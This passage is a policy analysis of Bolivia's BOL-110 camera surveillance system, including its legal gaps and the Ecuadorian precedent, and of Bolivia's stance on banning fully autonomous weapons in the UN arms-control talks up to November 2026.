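The modest version of this case is good. A dispatcher who can see where the patrol cars are will usually send help faster than one who has to ask each crew by radio, and video can help convict a robber or clear someone wrongly accused. These benefits depend on maintenance, not facial recognition, and Cochabamba's experience is a warning about how maintenance can go wrong.

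Romero's promise is much harder to support. León Coronado points to Ecuador, where CEIEC had installed a similar system years earlier, and writes that nobody had reported a fall in crime as a result. Ecuador's murder rate did fall for several years after the system arrived, then rose steeply in the 2020s with the cameras still in place. Neither trend is good evidence of whether the cameras work, because gangs, prisons and the drug trade affect the murder rate far more.

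A fair test of the system would compare changes in response times and robberies in La Paz and El Alto after August 2019 with changes in cities it had not reached. Even with good data, the results would be hard to interpret, because mass protests began within about two months of the opening and pandemic restrictions followed in March 2020. Law 264 makes a National Observatory for Citizen Security responsible for collecting crime statistics and evaluating police performance. Response times would probably be the best measure for it to start with, since a control room affects them directly.

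### Did China export a means of political control?

Critics of BOL-110 suspect that China sold Bolivia a way to control political opponents in the name of fighting crime. They are right only if the system can track individuals and Bolivian law does little to prevent that. The critics also rely on what happened in Ecuador. The most serious version of their charge is true only if Bolivian officials misused the system.

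The technical capacity is partly established. Operators with several hundred cameras can follow a known person across parts of a city, but slowly and with a lot of staff time. Working facial recognition would reduce that work enough to follow many people at once, so the uncertainty about the software matters a great deal. Diálogo Américas relays a broader warning from the Colombian magazine Semana that facial recognition and digital surveillance might open up medical records, political affiliations and bank accounts. Street cameras could do that only if the state connected the camera system to other databases.

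Bolivia copied the general design of BOL-110 from Ecuador's ECU 911, which CEIEC also supplied. Each system is named after an emergency number and puts calls, cameras and dispatch in one control room. In April 2019 the New York Times reported that ECU 911's images also went to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following and intimidating opponents of the former president, Rafael Correa. León Coronado cites this investigation as evidence that fears of persecution had proved justified in some cases.

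The precedent is worrying because the images were so easy to divert. A second agency can watch the same footage without installing new cameras, and the people filmed have no way of noticing. But Ecuador chose to send the images to the intelligence service, and buying a similar system doesn't show that Bolivian officials did the same.

CEIEC's work in Venezuela adds to the suspicion. On 30 November 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the company for supporting Nicolás Maduro's government in undermining democracy, including by helping it restrict internet access and conduct digital surveillance of opponents. The sanctions freeze any assets CEIEC has under American jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with it. The stated grounds did not concern Bolivia, and China Eximbank continued to finance BOL-110, paying out another $5.5 million on the first loan in 2021.

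The critics' strongest argument is legal. Law 264 had authorised police surveillance systems seven years before BOL-110, so León Coronado slightly overstates the case in saying that the government created the system without a prior law or regulation. But article 47 sets no limits on whom the police may watch or how long they may keep the video. Article 50 requires banks, public offices and crowded entertainment venues to install cameras, and gives the police access to the recordings "for investigative purposes" without mentioning a judge. Neither article mentions facial recognition.

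In 2019 the government introduced a bill specifically for BOL-110, PL 441/2019-2020, which by León Coronado's account would have widened these powers. Article 23 would have required public institutions to connect their data to the system, with AGETIC supervising the links. Such connections could turn a camera network into a tool for building files on people. Article 9 would have barred public bodies from refusing requests by the Interministerial Commission for Citizen Security for information about a particular person. Under Law 264, the commission's members are the ministers of government, defence, justice, health, education and communication.

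Article 25 of the bill would have made all information generated by BOL-110 confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, because crime victims and passers-by don't want strangers to see them on video. But a blanket rule could also hide the software's error rate and the log of who had searched for whom. It would also fit badly with Law 264, which includes transparency among its principles and requires information on citizen security to be available to the public. The assembly suspended debate on the bill during the conflict over the October 2019 election. The lack of a data protection law makes these gaps worse.

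Neither León Coronado nor Diálogo Américas reports a case in which officials used BOL-110 against an opponent, a journalist or an activist. The two experts Diálogo Américas interviewed worked in the Dominican Republic and Peru, and they spoke about what authorities could do with such systems. The magazine's publisher also had an interest in the story, because the United States was competing with China for influence in the region and had been on bad terms with Morales for years. This is a reason to check the magazine's claims but not to dismiss them, and several of its details come from Bolivian officials and newspapers. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that police didn't misuse the system, because the police hold the logs that would contain the best evidence of an improper search.

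Whatever Morales intended, the system did not keep him in power. The police ran the cameras, and police units in several cities mutinied during his last days in office. The ministry that directs the police has changed hands three times since. Each government has had reason to fear what its rivals might do with the same control room. This could make it easier for Bolivia's divided assembly to agree on limits on searches and an outside check of the search logs than on most other laws.

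## Bolivia's call for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons

Bolivia has taken a more definite position on AI in weapons than on AI in policing. On 17 April 2015, while Evo Morales was president, its delegation told a UN meeting in Geneva that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. Bolivia was the seventh state to call for a ban, according to *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016), a list kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Bolivia's later positions appear in joint statements with other Latin American states.

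The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can stop the others from opening negotiations.

### What counts as fully autonomous

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Cuba offered nearly the same definition at the 2015 meeting, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2015), the campaign's account of the week. A weapon that takes off, navigates and lands by itself does not meet the definition unless it also selects and attacks targets on its own.

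A remotely piloted drone therefore falls outside the definition, because a pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires, even if an autopilot flies the aircraft. The Russian delegation reminded the 2015 meeting that states had already agreed to leave drones out of the discussion. But the same aircraft would meet the definition if its software could pick out a vehicle and fire on it.

Missile defence is a harder case. A rocket can arrive within seconds, so some defence systems have an automatic mode that detects it, classes it as a threat and fires before the crew can react. The definition, read literally, covers these systems, but they target objects in flight and guard a small area, and the crew can switch them off. A treaty that exempted them would need an extra condition, such as prohibiting only weapons that attack people or that lack "meaningful human control".

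A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. If an operator sees the target through a camera and confirms the attack, the munition is much like a piloted drone. If it searches for anything that matches a stored pattern, such as a radar signal, and attacks without an operator's approval, it is fully autonomous. One model could offer both modes, and a person who saw the strike from the ground could not tell which mode was in use. Inspectors checking whether a state was obeying a ban would have the same problem.

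### A ban, a two-tier treaty or a declaration

A preemptive ban would prohibit these weapons before they came into general use. The usual precedent is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which Human Rights Watch (2015), a co-founder of the campaign, proposed as a model.

The two-tier approach prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In a guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, says the prohibited tier would cover weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on where and for how long they could operate. Missile defence would normally fall into the second tier.

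The two approaches may be closer than they sound, because much of the dispute is about what "control" means. Human Rights Watch (2015) told the April meeting that any state requiring meaningful human control was already supporting a ban on fully autonomous weapons. That is true if control means that a person approves each target. But if choosing the area and the hour gives a commander enough control, a two-tier treaty could allow a weapon that picks its own targets within those limits, even though it would still meet the definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

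The American-led *Declaración política sobre uso responsable de inteligencia artificial y autonomía* (2024) requires much less of governments than a binding ban would. It is based on the view that military AI can and should be ethical, responsible and good for international security, and it affirms that military use of AI must comply with existing international law. States that endorse it make a political commitment but take on no new treaty obligations.

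SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, argues that the international debate misleadingly looks like a yes-or-no choice about a treaty because governments rarely explain their positions in detail there. The details of Bolivia's position are especially hard to determine because it has said so little on its own behalf.

### The statement of April 2015

Representatives of 90 countries attended the meeting, which ran from 13 to 17 April. Bolivia had not spoken on the subject before, and it spoke very late in the meeting. According to Wareham, it made its statement after the chair had presented a draft report on the week's discussions. *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015), an archive of the speeches by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists Bolivia as the last state on the final day.

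In support of the ban, the delegation argued that nobody should delegate the right to life, and it doubted that international humanitarian law and human rights law were sufficient for the problems these weapons pose. Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) quotes Bolivia as saying that the right to life "should not be delegated to a machine". Its footnote leads back to Wareham's report, which paraphrases the argument without the words "to a machine", so the quotation may not be exact.

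The mention of human rights law widened the argument beyond war. Humanitarian law governs armed conflict, while human rights law also applies when police confront a crowd. The U.S. delegation made a similar distinction that week in *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), saying it expected human rights and national law to play a vital role in any use of such weapons for law enforcement, border control or crowd control.

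Bolivia's 2009 constitution gives the call for a ban some support. Article 10 declares the country a pacifist state that promotes a culture of peace and rejects wars of aggression. But the article also reserves the right to self-defence, so it would not obviously forbid an autonomous weapon that guarded a border. The right to life in article 15 is closer to what the delegation argued in Geneva. Neither article mentions autonomous weapons, and a later government could drop the call for a ban without amending the constitution.

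Bolivia was the seventh or eighth to call for a ban, depending on when Palestine did so. Pakistan had called for one in May 2013, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Cuba in May 2014, and Ghana one day before Bolivia. Wareham lists Palestine among the first-time supporters at the April meeting, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list dates its call to November. The campaign counted 19 supporters in *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2017) and 30 in *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2020).

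The first three Latin American countries on the list, Ecuador, Cuba and Bolivia, all belonged at the time to ALBA, a left-wing alliance founded by Cuba and Venezuela, which may help explain the timing. Chile, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, none of them ALBA members, had joined the list by May 2017, so the alliance doesn't explain the position's wider appeal.

### Bolivia's record since 2015

Human Rights Watch called the 2015 statement Bolivia's "first and only comment" on the subject as of August 2020. Bolivia attended one of the eight CCW meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2019. Brazil and Chile attended all eight, and in 2018 they joined Austria in proposing negotiations on a binding treaty.

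Bolivia acted similarly on landmines. According to The Monitor, which tracks compliance with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, Bolivia skipped the mine ban treaty's 2014 review conference and attended its 2018 meeting without making a statement. It still regularly filed its annual reports and voted for the supporting UN resolution. Bolivia's silence in Geneva is therefore weak evidence that it changed its mind about autonomous weapons, though it does show that Bolivia left most of the work to others.

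Bolivia's clearest later commitment came on 24 February 2023, when 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén communiqué at a conference in Costa Rica, as Moyes reported in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023). The region has 33 sovereign states, so Bolivia was among them. The signatories promised to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty "with prohibitions and regulations", as quoted in *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The communiqué set no timetable. Moyes, who works for the British disarmament group Article 36, valued it partly because it brought in Caribbean states that do not take part in the CCW.

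"Prohibitions and regulations" is the language of the two-tier approach. Bolivia could accept it without abandoning its 2015 call for a ban, because a two-tier treaty could still prohibit every weapon Bolivia had in mind. But the phrase doesn't specify which weapons would be prohibited and which would be regulated, so the joint position Bolivia has supported since 2023 is compatible with either a strict ban or a fairly narrow one.

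A second group document followed in 2024, when the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on autonomous weapons in report A/79/88. The United Nations lists Bolivia there in a single entry with Andorra, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Spain and other Ibero-American states, which suggests a joint reply. The entry is evidence that Bolivia stayed with the group, but it is not a national statement like the one from 2015.

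Votes in the General Assembly would be better evidence, since each state casts its own. The assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In the most recent vote, on 29 October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members voted in favour, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The other 30 voted against, abstained or did not vote. Given those numbers and its record, Bolivia probably voted in favour, but its votes on the four resolutions remain unconfirmed.

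Bolivia did not sponsor the 2025 resolution. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 21 original sponsors and ten additional ones, including Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Ecuador, Mexico and Venezuela. States often vote for resolutions they haven't sponsored, so this doesn't indicate opposition. The draft dates from 14 October 2025, when Luis Arce was still president, so Bolivia's low profile began before Rodrigo Paz took office.

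### Should states ban the weapons early?

Bolivia's first reason was that killing a person, if it is ever justified, requires a human to weigh that person's life and make the decision. A machine that matches sensor readings to a target profile does neither. Chile told the same meeting that it was unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies.

Israel suggested that careful use of autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the laws of war, and Canada asked about the dignity of people whose lives the weapons could save. A machine doesn't fire out of fear or revenge, and if it hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, it would be hard to reject on grounds of dignity alone. Supporters of a ban can reply that dignity concerns how a person dies as well as how many die, and that the safety benefit was hypothetical in 2015, while the loss of human judgement would be certain.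 The second reply seems stronger, but it depends on test results and could weaken as the technology improves.

Another argument concerns accountability. If an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance that the commander did not choose as a target, in a situation the programmer did not foresee, a court cannot punish the weapon. *Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch study, argued that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible. Defenders of existing law answer that the commander who launched the weapon remains responsible for using it lawfully, and that a state must answer for what its forces do. This answer works well if the commander could predict roughly what the weapon would attack, but badly if the weapon searches a large area for days. The accountability argument is therefore quite good support for limiting how long and over what area a weapon can operate, but weaker support for banning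 systems whose behaviour a commander can predict.

Proliferation may matter most to a country like Bolivia, which is far more likely to face these weapons than to build them. Iraq's delegation reported in 2015 that Islamic State had bought armed drones on the black market, and asked how states could keep autonomous weapons from terrorists. Pakistan thought the weapons would encourage war. A treaty banning them could stop arms companies in member states from producing finished weapons that others might buy or steal, but it would not bind armed groups, and anyone can adapt some of the necessary software from civilian products. The ban's effect would also depend heavily on whether the main producers joined. In 2015, the United States and Israel were the only two states that explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

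The case for acting early is that governments give up weapons more easily before their armed forces have bought them, trained with them and planned around them. Ghana asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "before they are fully developed". The ban on blinding lasers shows that this can work, but it is an imperfect precedent because a blinding laser is a specific device with a specific effect, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons through software. Armed forces also have more reason to want autonomy than blinding lasers.

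Acting early also means writing rules for weapons that few people have seen. *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015), from the American security think tank CNAS, pointed out that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet and were hard to picture. South Korea wanted common understandings before any ban. The Future of Life Institute replies that states began negotiating on cluster munitions before they had agreed on a definition, and left that question until the end. This is a good answer to the demand for a definition first, but the final text could still be vague, and could unintentionally cover missile defence or miss a loitering munition with two modes.

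The word "preemptive" has since become less accurate. In 2015 Germany said that such weapons did not exist and that no state seemed to be developing them. By November 2026 the campaign maintained that armed forces had already used or tested autonomous weapons, especially since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Teletica's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026), an AFP story on a Costa Rican news site. If that is right, a treaty is more urgent, but it would have to remove some weapons from service as well as prevent new ones, which weakens the comparison with blinding lasers.

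The broadest objection to a ban is that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States told the 2015 meeting that any use of autonomous weapons would have to comply with applicable law, and Britain was not convinced that further legislation would add anything. In the 2021 talks, however, most CCW members wanted a new treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

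Human Rights Watch (2014) had answered that if existing law could deal with every objectionable weapon, nobody would have needed the CCW. That shows only that a special rule is sometimes useful. The organisation Article 36, named after the provision, replied more specifically in 2015 that few states carry out the reviews, and that those that do publish little about them and apply different standards. Two governments could examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions without either having to explain itself. A treaty could set one standard for both. Its reply is the best answer to the claim that current law suffices, and it supports Bolivia's second reason from 2015, though it supports a two-tier treaty just as well as a ban.

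### Where the talks stand

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has held the CCW's formal discussions since 2017. In 2023 states asked it to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a "rolling text", which the group revised from session to session.

Automated Decision Research monitors government positions, and its *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that support negotiations based on this text, including 70 CCW members. There were 46 at the end of 2025. At the March 2026 session, 41 states expressed support, 26 of them for the first time, and four more joined at the final session, which ended on 4 September. At some point, 130 states have supported a binding treaty in general.

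Bolivia's commitment at Belén is part of that general support, but it doesn't show that Bolivia backed this particular text, and whether Bolivia is among the 76 is unconfirmed. Brazil presented a joint statement in September supported by 47 countries, so a government could join without preparing its own speech. Automated Decision Research names Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama among the most frequent speakers in March, but not Bolivia.

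The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, and the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what came next. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

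*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the conference's 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Teletica was more hopeful, reporting in its headline that countries were opening the way to a global pact. Both accounts can be right if governments agreed to keep working towards rules without promising to make them binding. Supporters of a ban could also negotiate outside the CCW, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto, but the states that build the weapons might not take part.

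Both GGE sessions of 2026, the October vote and the Review Conference all took place under Paz. His government does not appear to have withdrawn or repeated the 2015 call or the Belén commitment. Signing the next joint statement that Brazil circulates would be its easiest way to settle whether it still supports them.
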